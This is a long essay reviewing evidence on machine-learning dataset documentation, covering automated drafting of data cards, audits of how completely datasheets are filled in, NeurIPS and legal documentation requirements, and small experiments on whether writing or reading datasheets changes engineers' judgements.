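The facts on a card often depend on judgements, such as annotators' guesses about age. Somebody also has to decide which facts matter, since a program will calculate the share of photographs from the largest single source only if a person thought to include that question. Pushkarna and colleagues worry that automation could make a poor dataset look legitimate, and this risk is greatest when every number on the card is correct.

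Software can sometimes find reasons, too. If a project report explains why staff photographed people outside the clinic, a language model can find the explanation, and there is little point in making someone retype it. A more useful distinction is whether anybody has already recorded the answer. Software can draft the recorded answers and list the remaining questions for the producer. For an average paper in *CroissantMiner*, the producer would have about 11 questions to answer instead of 30.

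Drafts would be easier to check if each answer came with its source. The small models that wrote MetaGAI's drafts had to attach a supporting quotation to every answer. One of the setups in *CroissantMiner* had a similar rule and deleted long answers if their quotations weren't in the paper. It also left more answerable fields empty than any other setup. These gaps seem acceptable if a producer will fill them, but not if the draft goes straight into a catalogue.

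Checking a draft can lead to a different answer than writing one from scratch. Arda and colleagues repeated their checks on ten papers, giving people drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Against the new checked answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930 and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634, apparently because people kept much of whichever draft they saw. The sample is small, and some of this is harmless, since two different answers can both be acceptable. But a producer who reads a fluent explanation of a decision may approve it without remembering whether it was the real reason.

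Checking also takes work. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that automation often moves labour instead of removing it, and can hide it. If a platform drafted Croissant records for 1,000 datasets and made errors at the rate that the volunteers found, about 3,700 of the 30,000 answers would need replacing, and somebody would have to read all 30,000 to find them. The original producers could do this fairly quickly because they know their data. A stranger would have to read the papers, and couldn't check anything that the papers don't mention.

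How much to automate should probably depend on the dataset's age. When a team is planning a new dataset, there is no paper for a model to draft from, and the team's answers can still change the plan. If the transport authority's staff had to explain in advance where they would find passengers with mobility aids, they might choose five clinics instead of one. Even an accurate draft written a year later could only describe the mistake. Gebru and colleagues' objection is much weaker for a dataset that came out years ago. Its producers may have moved on to other work, so a draft that someone has checked is better than an empty card.

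## How completely is documentation filled in, and do requirements help?

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 72 per cent of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 had no dataset card or a blank one. Cards that aren't blank are seldom complete. Completeness here means the share of a template's questions that have an answer, regardless of its quality. This measure is crude, but it shows which questions producers skip, and these are much the same everywhere.

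### Three audits

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They built a checklist largely from the datasheet questions and looked for each item on the web page where people download the data. Each item that applied to a dataset scored 1 if the information was there and 0 if it wasn't. Very few datasets scored above 50 per cent.

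| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| What each record represents | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the producers collected the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| When the producers collected the data | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and for what pay | 8% |
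| Consent (datasets about people only) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |

The consent figure is even worse than it looks, because it amounts to two datasets out of the 38 that were about people.

Some results depended heavily on the repository. All 25 datasets from OpenML had information about missing values, and none of the 25 from Hugging Face did. The reverse was true for information about updates, so a difference in the producers' overall diligence would not explain the results. Rondina and colleagues attribute many of these differences to the sites' metadata fields, since information tends to appear where the page has a field for it. This is encouraging for form designers, although a field for missing values is much easier to fill in than one for consent.

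None of the 100 pages had an erratum or an explanation of what happens to older versions. With 100 popular datasets, someone has probably found a mistake in at least one that its page doesn't list.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared a random sample of 321 Hugging Face dataset cards with the platform's template. The sections on the dataset's description and structure had content in about two-thirds of the cards. The section on how the dataset was created had content in 17 per cent, and the one on considerations for use, such as biases and limitations, in 9 per cent. Only 12 per cent of cards had information about the annotators, 21 per cent about the curators (the people who collect and clean the data) and 18 per cent about who the source was. The licence appeared in 41 per cent.

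These percentages cover only the cards that had something in them. If the sample was representative, only about 3 per cent of all datasets on the platform had a card with information about annotators. Some of the blanks are harmless, since a dataset like Pang and Lee's film reviews has no annotators to describe, but a reader can't tell whether a section was left blank because it didn't apply or because nobody bothered to fill it in. The platform has grown enormously since 2022, so the figures describe Hugging Face in that year, not today. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* later found that the most popular datasets there had much fuller cards than the rest.

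Both audits looked in one place, so they would have missed anything the producers had written elsewhere. In *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) searched websites, code repositories, README files, catalogue entries and research papers for documentation of nine speech datasets that differed in purpose and origin. All nine had a summary, and eight stated the intended tasks and the reasons for choosing the recordings.

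Eight of the nine datasets had information about the speakers' gender, but only two about accent, one about age and one about nationality. None covered the speakers' education or the languages they grew up with. These details matter because speech recognition works worse for some accents and ages than others, and developers can't correct an imbalance in the data if they don't know who the speakers are. Four of the datasets reused existing recordings, such as audiobooks and online videos, and Reid and Williams found no record that the speakers had agreed to this use. Nine hand-picked datasets are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but in these nine, information was still missing after a thorough search.

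Reid and Williams also interviewed 13 people who worked with speech or similar data. One had used a very popular dataset for some time before listening to the recordings and realising that all the speakers were North American. The dataset's creators had stated this in their paper. An auditor who read the paper would count the question as answered, even though a regular user of the data hadn't known the answer.

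### The same gaps in recent work

Across the three audits, producers usually describe what is in a dataset and what it is for. They tend to leave out information about the subjects, collectors and annotators, and about the harm the data might cause. Readers can't recover most of the missing information from the files, so the documentation often leaves out what they most need from it.

The work from 2025 and 2026 covers different material, so it can't show whether completeness has improved, but the gaps are similar to those found earlier. *AI Data Development* applied its scorecard to a selection of datasets. MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, did well on motivation and composition, but its consent documentation was incomplete and it had no separate data dictionary. A dataset on reoffending had minimal information about preprocessing. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a study of automatic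 card writing, found that the data cards in its collection covered structure and collection well but underrepresented privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations for every type of data.

Research papers document datasets more completely than web pages do, though the two differ in which parts they fill in. Arda and colleagues found no answer for 12 per cent of the core fields and 36 per cent of the responsible-AI fields in the 102 papers whose Croissant records people checked. Across all 602 papers in their collection, those introducing question-answering datasets documented the most fields on average (21.0 of 30) and those introducing robotics datasets the fewest (17.7).

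Licence information was much rarer in the checked papers than on the download pages that Rondina and colleagues examined. Almost all the papers covered limitations, while hardly any of the download pages had a warning about unsuitable uses. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different datasets and the questions don't match exactly. Still, it suggests that authors explain limitations to reviewers and licences to downloaders, and that someone choosing a dataset should read both the paper and the download page.

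### Why producers leave questions blank

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 14 people at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. The researchers asked each person to answer the full list of datasheet questions (51 by their count) for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. They analysed 11 of the resulting datasheets and found that only one had consistently detailed answers.

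Participants complained about how long the exercise took, and one called the number of questions "mind-boggling". Most people took between 30 minutes and three hours. The participant who wrote the one detailed datasheet spent five or six hours, but only one or two of those went on the answers. The rest went on noting where the company already kept each piece of information, an extra task for the study. A good datasheet therefore didn't take much longer to write than a poor one, at least for this person. A shorter form might help, but it probably wouldn't be enough.

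Motivation seems to have been a bigger problem. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," said one participant, whose job was to ship products. Several wanted only enough documentation to establish whether they had permission to use a dataset. Some thought the code that produced the data was the best documentation. Readers didn't provide much encouragement either. One participant reported that colleagues would glance at the team's wiki page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions.

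Other answers were missing because the person filling in the form didn't have them. People who received processed data often didn't know how another team had collected it, and those who worked with raw data couldn't say how others would clean or label it. Only one participant asked a colleague for help, and that was to confirm an answer. The rest left gaps or wrote that they were unsure, partly because some didn't know whether finding out was their responsibility.

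Participants also had trouble with the ethical questions. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. One objected to "speculating" about the data's effect on the people in it, and another said it was impossible to predict the future. Most didn't connect the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. These reactions are reasonable for engineers who have never had to make such judgements at work, but the resulting datasheets contain no warnings.

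Some people did defend documentation. One team had started writing its own short datasheets after a useful dataset turned out to be unusable because nobody had recorded where it came from. Losing a dataset this way is a more persuasive reason to document than a principle is, but it only persuades people once the dataset is already unusable.

Heger and colleagues stress that they weren't evaluating datasheets used as Gebru and colleagues intended. The participants received all the questions at once in a Word document, without guidance on when to answer each one. Most were documenting internal datasets, and ten of the 14 chose data that arrives continuously, for which the questions weren't designed. For example, a question about when the data was collected is bound to annoy people whose company has been gathering it since it was founded. A team preparing a public release might try harder. The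 two participants who were planning one liked the maintenance questions that others considered irrelevant.

The review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues suggests that these problems extend beyond one company. They found that designers tend to make individuals responsible for work that depends on their institution, such as finding out what annotators earned. Some tools also require what the reviewers call "ethical interpretive labor". CrowdWorksheets, a form for documenting annotation, includes a question about whether any perspectives would be harmful to include. Answering it well takes knowledge of the communities concerned, but many people who fill in such forms have only technical training.

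Designers might have noticed these difficulties sooner if they had consulted the people who fill in the forms. A designer who had watched 14 people struggle with 51 questions would probably have changed the form. But stakeholders' suggestions shaped only two of the 51 tools in the review, and only eight of its 59 publications were studies of how a tool worked in practice. The review doesn't show whether consultation leads to fuller cards, because the reviewers didn't compare completion rates between tools designed with and without users.

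### What NeurIPS requires

If producers have little reason to document their data, someone else can give them one. The clearest example is NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, which opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Publishing there helps researchers' careers, so the organisers can require documentation that a hosting site can only suggest.

| Year | What authors of new datasets had to provide |
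|---|---|
| 2021 | Documentation and intended uses, in a format of their choice, with a public link and a licence |
| 2022 | An explicitly stated, valid licence |
| 2025 | A permanent public home for the data and a Croissant file |
| 2026 | Responsible-AI metadata within the Croissant file |

The track's early rules left the documentation format open. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for spotting unusual objects in images, reproduces the checklist, where one item recommends formats including datasheets, nutrition labels and data statements. The paper's answer to that item is "Yes", and it has a complete datasheet attached. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), which traces the track's policies, argues that the rules have still mostly produced descriptive metadata.

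The 2025 change let software check part of the documentation. According to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*, authors whose file types Croissant couldn't handle still had to submit a file, but it could contain only general metadata and a description of the resources. The latest rule, which NeurIPS (2026) announced in May, is the first to require the responsible-AI fields, but the conference's hosting guidelines specify only a "minimal" set of them.

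### Scores under the early rules

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed the track's datasets against librarians' and archivists' long-established standards for data curation, the practice of looking after data from the decision to collect it to its storage and reuse. They turned these standards into a scoring rubric and tried it on 25 datasets. Machine-learning researchers found the rubric hard to apply at first, partly because some terms have different meanings in machine learning and data curation.

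The team then revised the rubric and extended the work to 60 datasets published between 2021 and 2023, as reported in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024). The final rubric has 18 elements in five groups: scope, ethics, data handling, data quality, and long-term data management. For each element, the documentation passes or fails a minimum standard. If it passes, it can then receive full, partial or no credit against a higher standard.

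In the last round, two reviewers scored each of 30 randomly selected datasets. The best dataset met 86 per cent of the 18 minimum standards, and the worst met 39 per cent, or about seven. Documentation was weakest on environmental footprint, ethical considerations, data management, and how the creators' viewpoint had shaped the data. Reviewers agreed closely, with a median of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, probably in part because they could read each other's assessments and revise their own.

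All of these datasets had passed peer review at a conference that required documentation, so the requirement didn't guarantee good documentation. But the rubric is stricter than the conference's rules were. The 2021 checklist didn't require documentation to cover environmental footprint, so a fail on that element isn't evidence that authors ignored instructions. The scores also don't show how the same authors would have documented their data without any rules.

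### Do the rules make a difference?

To find out whether requirements help, a researcher would need to compare documentation from before and after a rule took effect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It may be impossible for the track's general documentation rule, because the track has had that rule since it began.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) provides the closest available evidence by comparing 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers from scientific data journals. Sixty-five per cent of the NeurIPS papers discussed limits on how far the data generalises, compared with 8 per cent of the journal papers. Social concerns were discussed in 58 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 12 per cent of the journal papers.

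The gaps are large, but the two groups differ in much more than their rules. Data journals publish many kinds of scientific measurements, and a dataset on soil acidity raises few social concerns. The comparison is fairer for language datasets, which appear in both groups. Among these, 72 per cent of the NeurIPS papers described the context in which people spoke or wrote, compared with 17 per cent in the journals. The rules may not explain all of this gap either, because machine-learning researchers had been debating biased datasets for years by then, and those who cared most about documentation may have been the most likely to submit to a track devoted to data.

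The Croissant rule offers a cleaner test of whether requirements help. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 (86 per cent) had a Croissant file that software could retrieve. Of the other 71 papers, 69 had no public link to a dataset, and some of these may have been exempt because they introduced testing software instead of data. Of the 425 papers with a link, 423 had a file.

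However, the responsible-AI part of the file was optional that year, and few authors used it, as NeurIPS acknowledged in its account of the 2025 track. Almost all authors provided the compulsory part of the same file. Because this comparison covers the same authors, files and conference, it is the best available evidence that requirements get fields filled in.

Compliance in 2025 is weaker evidence that the new rule for 2026 will produce useful answers. Complying often took little more than uploading the data, because hosting sites can generate most of a basic Croissant file, but they can't generate an account of the data's biases. Even the easy fields were sometimes missing. Initially, 11.9 per cent of submissions lacked a licence and 4.9 per cent lacked a description, which the organisers attributed to authors learning a new format.

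Authors and reviewers were fairly positive about the 2025 rules. Of the 851 authors who answered a survey, 63 per cent considered the hosting and metadata requirements effective or very effective at improving standards, and 16 per cent had difficulty with hosting, often because of very large files. Among 155 reviewers, 69 per cent found the automatic metadata reports useful, while 11 per cent had judged the datasets from the papers alone. The survey measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the documentation improved.

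The 2026 rule makes a before-and-after study possible. Researchers could draw random samples of datasets from the 2025 and 2026 tracks, hide the year, and have trained reviewers score both with the curation rubric. They could do the same for a conference whose rules didn't change, to allow for any general improvement. If scores on ethics and limitations rose at NeurIPS but stayed flat elsewhere, much of the increase would be due to the rule.

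### What the law requires

Laws that require dataset documentation mostly apply to companies that develop models or AI systems, so someone who only publishes a dataset usually has no duty to document it. Some of the required documents are public summaries, and others are technical files for regulators or business customers. The table gives the main provisions on training data in three laws as passed in 2024.

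| Law | For the public | For regulators or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, on an official template | Technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | A high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources and whether they contain personal information | No separate file |
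| Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) | No dataset documentation | Summaries of training data and of the checks on it, for businesses that use a high-risk system |

The EU's law names datasheets in its list of what the technical file for a high-risk system should contain, and Colorado's gives dataset cards as an example of a suitable format. Lawmakers in both places have since revisited their rules on high-risk systems, so a company should check the current text and dates before relying on the 2024 versions.

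This kind of public summary won't help much with choosing a dataset. It describes all the data that went into a model, which could come from thousands of sources, in terms general enough to protect trade secrets. The technical file might contain the details a careful reader wants about labelling and gaps, but they will probably never see it.

### Complete and uninformative

Rules and audits both count an answer towards completeness even if it is worthless. Heger and colleagues collected examples of such answers. Asked why the dataset existed, one participant replied that it was for training a model. Another, asked to describe the labels, wrote that the comments were labelled. Many answered "Yes" to a question about supporting older versions and ignored the request to explain how. One participant concluded that a form full of one-line answers would probably be acceptable.

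Here are two possible cards for the bus-stop photographs, with five questions each.

| Question | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the authority create the dataset? | To train a model | To train and test software that alerts drivers to waiting passengers |
| How did staff collect the photographs? | With cameras | At bus stops in spring. Of the 120 photographs showing a mobility aid, 90 come from two days outside one clinic |
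| Who labelled them? | Annotators | |
| Does the dataset have known biases? | It may have some | Labels show visible mobility aids only, so they miss many disabled people |
| Are there uses to avoid? | Anything unlawful | Identifying disabled people |

Card A is 100 per cent complete and card B is 80 per cent complete. A program that checks for empty fields would accept card A and reject card B, though card A contains almost nothing that a reader couldn't have guessed. If the authority had to fill the gap in card B to get it published, its staff might well just write "annotators". The card would then be complete, but readers could no longer tell from it that nobody had kept a record.

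Rondina and colleagues treat completeness as only the first thing to check, before correctness and other qualities. Reviewers using the curation rubric check both whether a question is answered and what the answer contains, but each dataset needs two trained reviewers. The NeurIPS track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, so scoring all of them this way could take nearly 4,000 assessments. This may be why the automatic checks look for missing fields instead.

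## Do people who write or read the documentation judge datasets better?

Documentation can improve decisions only if writing or reading it changes what somebody thinks about the data. The evidence on writers comes mainly from two Google case studies. The evidence on readers comes from one small randomised experiment, interviews, and some experiments on related questions.

### Two teams that wrote cards

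In the first case study by Pushkarna and colleagues, annotators had labelled the apparent age and gender of people in photographs for fairness research. Such labels are easy to misuse, and the staff who reviewed the project against the company's AI principles recommended a data card. The team already knew its data well, but its analyses were scattered over several documents. Writing the card mostly meant organizing them, which took a few days.

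The reviewers made the card more useful by questioning the "unknown" ages, nearly 40 per cent of the total. In response, the team added a section on how small many of the people appeared. Pushkarna and colleagues don't mention any change to the labels, so the gain was a better explanation of the same data. A careful reader could infer from the new section that a fairness test by age would mostly cover people close to the camera.

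The second team had noticed that some translation models inferred people's gender from their names. Earlier datasets contained too few names from outside America or uncommon in English, so the team built a more geographically varied set of biographies from Wikipedia. The card took the team about 20 hours and required it to explain how it had selected and reviewed the biographies and what it was assuming about them. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that the articles often don't establish a person's gender.

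The team therefore agreed to label "perceived gender" based on gendered words in the text, and to label biographies of groups "neutral". It also used the card to explain why the dataset has no non-binary people. Some discussions about the card turned out to be about the dataset, and the team remarked that such feedback would have been useful at the design stage.

These accounts show that documentation can lead a team to rethink its data. Someone else's question prompted the rethinking in the photograph project, while the writing itself partly prompted it in the translation project. Most designers in the review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues offered less evidence than this.

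But the case studies can't show how often this happens, because the designers of the format chose which two of the 22 cards written by Google's teams to describe at length. The designers also worked on both cards, so the effect of the template is mixed up with the effect of expert help. A team that spent 20 hours discussing its dataset with a designer and some critical colleagues might well have changed its mind without a template. The judgement that the biographies became a "more principled" dataset is the designers' own. To test it, somebody would have had to compare the original plan with the revised one on a measure chosen beforehand, such as how often independent checkers agreed with the gender labels.

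### A jewellery shop and a flawed set of faces

Boyd (2020) tested the effect of reading documentation in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to find faces in its security footage and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs described as a random sample of a larger dataset, but Boyd had picked them so that, by Boyd's estimate, 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed white people. Software trained on such data would probably make more mistakes with everyone else, which is serious if a mistake leads a shop to call the police.

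Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. It had the questions Gebru and colleagues proposed, with answers based on the documentation of a real dataset and some invented details. The datasheet disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to publication. It didn't cover the other problems Boyd had planted in the brief, such as the privacy of shoppers.

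Each engineer had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the photographs, thinking aloud throughout. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While thinking aloud | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
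| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64 per cent raised an issue unprompted, against 33 per cent of those without. This gap could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet made no difference, and the same 11 engineers would have raised an issue in either group, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15 per cent of the time. Adding the splits in the other direction that are at least as improbable brings the figure to 22 per cent. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test (0.22), and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

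The datasheet may still have had an effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of having no datasheet to 59 points in favour of having one. If the true rates matched those Boyd observed, a study would need about 80 to 100 engineers to have a good chance of confirming the difference. The title of Boyd's chapter states that datasheets help engineers "notice and understand ethical issues", which is more than the count can support.

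The gap is also smaller for unrepresentative faces, the fault that matters most to someone choosing training data. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five engineers with a datasheet and four without raised this problem while thinking aloud. These counts may be slightly off, because the breakdown adds up to 17 mentions of the issue over the whole session, while Boyd's text gives 15. A small gap is plausible because anyone who scrolls through the photographs can see that most of the people are white men.

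### What the engineers did with the datasheet

The recordings show that ten of the 11 engineers given the datasheet opened it without encouragement. Boyd had worried that nobody would read it and had planned to rebalance the groups if that happened. Three of the ten remarked on its length and turned to something else, but came back when they had questions about the data. The one engineer who never opened it was also the only one in the study who never mentioned an ethical issue, even when Boyd asked directly.

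Four engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two were reacting to the answer about consent. One asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" This is the clearest case of information in a datasheet that readers couldn't get from the files, since the photographs didn't show whether the subjects had consented. The other two began to think about bias while reading how the producers had selected the images. That passage was technical, which suggests that a plain account of sampling can prompt ethical questions without any ethical language.

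Engineers in the datasheet group also did most of their further thinking about ethical problems while the document was on screen. One wondered how the producers had established that every image contained a face. If they had used existing face-detection software, the dataset would include only faces that such software already finds easily. Another engineer at first joked through the document, saying "don't care" at one section after another. But they said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it.

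These episodes are good evidence that people will read a datasheet and reason from it, but weaker evidence of how much it adds, because there are few cases to compare them with. Only three engineers without a datasheet thought an issue through aloud before the interview, and all three spent longer on it than average. Boyd suggests that datasheets might make this thinking more efficient but considers three people too few to tell.

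Several features of the experiment could have affected the result. Boyd classified the engineers' remarks while watching recordings of their screens, and so knew who had a datasheet. Some remarks were ambiguous, such as an engineer calling facial recognition "scary", and Boyd decided not to compare how many minutes people took to notice a problem. The sessions took place during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias and policing were prominent in the news. That could have led more engineers in both groups to speak up, making any effect of the datasheet harder to see.

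Boyd also considers that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, but that those with a datasheet thought it was more acceptable to mention them. This could still be valuable in a workplace, since colleagues can't act on a worry that nobody voices. But a manager might get much the same effect with little effort by asking, although asking wouldn't reveal where the photographs came from. Every engineer without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview, and most needed no more than a question or two.

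The datasheet in the experiment was unusually candid. The audits of real documentation found that most producers leave out consent and unsuitable uses, and readers can't react to problems that aren't disclosed. The experiment therefore tested something close to the best case, and a typical half-finished datasheet would probably have less effect.

### Noticing a fault and choosing other data

Boyd's experiment doesn't show whether engineers who notice a problem also choose better datasets, because they had only one dataset. Nobody built a model whose mistakes Boyd could count, either. The experiment also didn't score how good the engineers' plans were, which would have been difficult because they disagreed about what a good plan would achieve. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. Two wanted the software to be equally accurate for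 everyone, which might require yet another mix.

Some of the proposed remedies were poor. Two engineers, one with a datasheet and one without, considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. The one with a datasheet dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too, while the other started looking for ways to automate it. A third engineer, who also had a datasheet, thought it was better for the shops to flag some innocent people than to miss a thief.

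Four of the 11 engineers with a datasheet considered replacing the dataset altogether, compared with none of the 12 without one (p ≈ 0.04). This is the closest any result comes to a choice of dataset. Boyd suggests that knowing more about the data's origins gave the four the confidence to reject it. This may be right, but Boyd picked out the pattern after the fact from a long list of remedies, and one uneven split in such a list is not surprising. The result also depends on what counts as rejecting the data. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project, which is a more drastic rejection. Counting that person makes the split four of 11 against one of 12 and raises the p-value to about 0.15.

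### How people decide that a dataset will do

Outside an experiment, people usually have several datasets to consider and little time. For *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 people who work with data, asking each about one successful and one unsuccessful search, and interviewed ten of them. Participants tended to begin with quick checks of things like the title, the source, the column names and a few sample rows. They looked further only if a dataset seemed promising.

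During the first pass, people took the mere existence of documentation as a sign of quality. One interviewee said some documents were "not super useful" but found it reassuring that they existed. Later, people opened the documentation to settle a particular doubt, such as when a column didn't mean what they had expected. Few seem to have read it from beginning to end. Liu and colleagues argue that better documents wouldn't change this, because skipping them is a sensible way to save effort.

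If first impressions work like this, a card can mislead without containing a false statement. In a list of search results, the bus-stop card filled with answers such as "With cameras" and "Annotators" would look just as reassuring as a good one, so a producer would get some of the benefit of documentation just by having it. The second use is more encouraging for the designers of data cards, because a reader with a specific doubt can find the answer more easily in a grid of short titled blocks than in six pages of prose.

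People looked for different things depending on their purpose. Those training a model or building an automated process cared about the data's structure, distribution and collection method, because errors would pass into everything downstream. Analysts wanted complete data from a credible source. Journalists and others presenting data to an audience could accept serious limitations as long as they could explain them. A caveat in a card might therefore lead an engineer to reject a dataset that a journalist would still use.

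People chose a workable dataset, often not the best one available. One interviewee took a free dataset because its precision was "good enough" and a more precise one cost money. Another chose a tidier source with narrower coverage over a rich but badly structured one. Documentation could affect such decisions by making the richer source easier to understand, even if it revealed no new faults. When documents didn't answer a question, people asked a colleague or the provider, and one journalist reported always learning more from such conversations.

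Liu and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of 36 people using a tool in which a language model finds data and drafts an answer to a question. These users spent much of their effort checking whether the tool had handled the data correctly. One recalculated a result and found that the tool had matched records by beach name, which wasn't unique. Users paid less consistent attention to how the data was collected or how much was missing. An answer can be calculated correctly from data that doesn't suit the question, so making calculations easy to inspect may draw attention away from the facts in a datasheet.

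The study describes how people reason and wasn't designed to measure how common each habit is. Most participants came through professional networks, and those in the survey and interviews were recalling past searches. A separate sample used the language-model tool and did different tasks, so the contrast between the two groups is suggestive at best.

### Has anyone tested the choice itself?

No published experiment seems to have asked people to choose between datasets while varying whether they had structured documentation, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit engineers who need to test software on people with wheelchairs, frames or canes, and offer them the bus-stop photographs, three other collections, and the option of rejecting all four. Experts who had examined the collections thoroughly would decide beforehand which answers were acceptable. Some engineers would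 get only the files, some would also get a plain README, and some would instead get the files and a data card with the same facts as the README. Comparing the card with the README would show whether the card's format helped, beyond the facts it contained. If 40 per cent of people chose well with the files alone and 60 per cent did with a card, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

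The nearest thing to such a test is an evaluation of a search tool. In *Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (2025), 12 people with experience in data work each looked for data for a task of their own, using three tools in random order: Kaggle's ordinary search, a basic version of DataScout that searches by meaning, and the full version. The full version also suggests better searches and filters, summarises each dataset, and uses a language model to note the dataset's merits and limitations for the task.

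| Tool | People who found a promising dataset | Average time to judge whether a dataset was suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle search | 7 of 12 | 134 seconds |
| Basic version | 6 of 12 | 115 seconds |
| Full version | 10 of 12 | 37 seconds |

The large time saving suggests that a short note about whether a dataset suits the task at hand may help a hurried reader more than a long general description. But the notes were tested together with better filters and search suggestions, so their separate effect is unknown. The study counted a search as successful if the person thought a dataset was promising, without checking whether it was. People using the full version were also less inclined to download the data for a closer look. They would therefore have been less likely to discover that a note was wrong, and in that case 37 seconds might be too short.

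Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested documentation for a proposed AI system instead of a dataset. They gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public either a full report on the system's risks and benefits or a short illustrated card, and had them write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is fairly strong evidence that a shorter, better designed document can help people argue a case, and it supports the general idea behind data cards. But a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong decision, and because everyone had some documentation, the study can't show whether having it is better than having none.

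Short documentation may also reduce trust. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Lower trust could be an improvement if a dataset has serious faults. To find out whether documentation helps, researchers should therefore include some bad datasets and measure whether people trust the right ones.

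Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, studied material closer to the content of a datasheet. They showed 27 people of various backgrounds explanations of the data behind four hypothetical AI systems. Participants felt that the explanations helped them reflect on how the systems had been trained, and that they mattered most when the stakes were high. The explanations also affected their trust. But the participants were judging finished systems and did not have to decide whether to accept or reject a dataset.

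### Better data or better-informed engineers?

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment that compared several ways of making predictions less biased. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of information on a job application. Some of the engineers received warnings and advice about the same kind of problem that dataset documentation is supposed to reveal, so the experiment is a useful comparison even though it did not test datasheets, data cards or any other dataset documentation.

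Every engineer received training data from an international survey of adult skills. Most got a sample that left out some kinds of people in a realistic way. The researchers then randomly assigned the engineers to one of four conditions.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | None | The basis for comparison |
| Sample without the selection problem | None | Less biased predictions |
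| Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the sample | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it, and overall the programs were worse than with the reminder alone |

The reminder was a warning about bias, but it mostly reduced variance. A program is biased if, for example, the scores it predicts for women are on average ten points too low, whereas high variance means that its errors are large but fall on both sides of the true score. Perhaps the reminder just made people work more carefully.

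The main numbers are mostly consistent, except for the share of freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people, so 8.2 million predictions would require 410 programs, which agrees with "about 400" engineers. But Cowgill and colleagues report that 60 freelancers made up 20 per cent of the total, and 60 is only 15 per cent of 400. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the conditions. A bigger limitation is that the published summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much the better data helped.

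About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to financial incentives, presumably because they had more to gain from extra work than those with poor data. That difference may also help to explain why so many engineers ignored the technical paper.

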